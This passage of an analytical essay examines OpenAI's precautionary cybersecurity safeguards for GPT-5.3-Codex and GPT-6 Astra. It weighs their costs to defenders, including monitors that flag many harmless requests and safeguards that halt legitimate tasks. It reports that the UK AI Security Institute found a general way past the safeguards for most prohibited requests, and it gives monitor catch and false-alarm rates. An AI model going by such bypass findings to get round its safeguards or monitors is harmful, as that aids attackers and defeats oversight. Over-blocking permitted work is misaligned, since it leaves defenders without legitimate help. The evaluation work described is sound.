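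OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model was "High" and was applying the safeguards because it could not rule this out. On the day of the release, however, chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had measured the danger. Such confusion makes a precaution harder to lift later.

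### How well the cyber safeguards worked

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used automated monitors to look for dangerous ones. The company could send risky traffic to a less capable model and restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly caused concern. People who often used the most sensitive abilities for legitimate work had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

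The UK government's AI Security Institute tested these safeguards before release and developed a general method of getting past them in about ten hours. The method worked at least once in 200 tries for about 78% of the prohibited requests in a set that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's own testers had spent 1,375 hours looking for such methods against earlier versions and found six that worked fully. Hours of testing are therefore a poor guide to how much protection a safeguard gives, since a skilled team may need far fewer to get past it.

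The safeguards could still be useful despite this result, because someone who has to make many attempts gives OpenAI more chances to notice and close the account. But the company could not assume that the safeguards would prevent all the harm, which raises the threshold probability for using them.

Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used early access differently, by having the model search real software for unknown flaws. It found some that they planned to report to the developers. Attackers can no longer use a flaw that a defender repairs first, so restricting the model sacrifices some security as well as money.

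### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI extended the safeguards for "High" models to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. It also judged later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to be "High". In August 2026 it announced that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the next level, "Critical".

OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also counts as "Critical" if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

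OpenAI then gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and had outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The perfect score shows that ExploitBench was too easy to measure the limit of Astra's ability. The result alone also could not have justified the classification, because the test uses known flaws and the definition of "Critical" requires a model to find new ones.

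OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to bypass safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The finding about Astra cannot show that GPT-5.3-Codex had been "High", because they are different models. It does support OpenAI's decision to introduce safeguards early, because the company had almost seven months to operate and improve them before it had a model it considered far more dangerous. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence, it might have been testing its first serious monitors on Astra.

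### What restricted access costs defenders

OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if its monitors also flagged harmless ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the main monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex caught about 78% of the dangerous requests, but 63% of the requests it flagged were not dangerous. It caught 89% of the model's dangerous answers, but 76% of the answers it flagged were not dangerous. Error rates on ordinary traffic may be quite different. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it expected the measures to affect only a very small part of that traffic.

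Counting only the monitor's mistakes understates the burden on defenders, because the monitor can also obstruct useful work when it correctly classifies a request as high-risk. For example, a security specialist testing a client's network may make requests that really are high-risk. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms also add cases to review and can delay the discovery of someone with bad intentions.

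The restrictions on Astra went further. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Users of ChatGPT or Codex might be able to review a flagged action, but the task would stop for customers who connect their own software to the model.

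These losses are largest when the model is most capable. A model that cannot find serious flaws is little use to attackers, but defenders also lose little when they cannot use it. Suppose restrictions cost 20 units in any case and prevent a loss of 500 if the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, they also prevent defensive work worth 100 units. The restrictions are worthwhile when

p × 500 > 20 + p × 100,

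which is whenever p is above 5%. If defenders lost the 100 units whether or not the model was dangerous, the threshold would be 24%. A company that includes the cost to defenders may therefore still have good reason to act on a fairly small probability of danger, as long as it does not also block routine security work that a weaker model could do.

By this reasoning, OpenAI was right to take precautions with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had passed all three tests, the trend was steep, and most users kept access to its cyber abilities by default. The monitor worked less well, because it missed some dangerous requests and flagged many safe ones. Improving the monitor would have helped defenders more than waiting for proof that the model was "High".

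The August precaution for Astra lasted only a few weeks before OpenAI had an answer about its abilities, so a false alarm would have done fairly little harm. After 1 September, OpenAI was no longer acting on a worst-case assumption about those abilities, but it still had to decide how much legitimate work to interrupt. Stopping a long task unrelated to cybersecurity harms defenders and customers without a matching gain in safety. The evidence that Astra is dangerous justifies only as many of these interruptions as the safeguards require.
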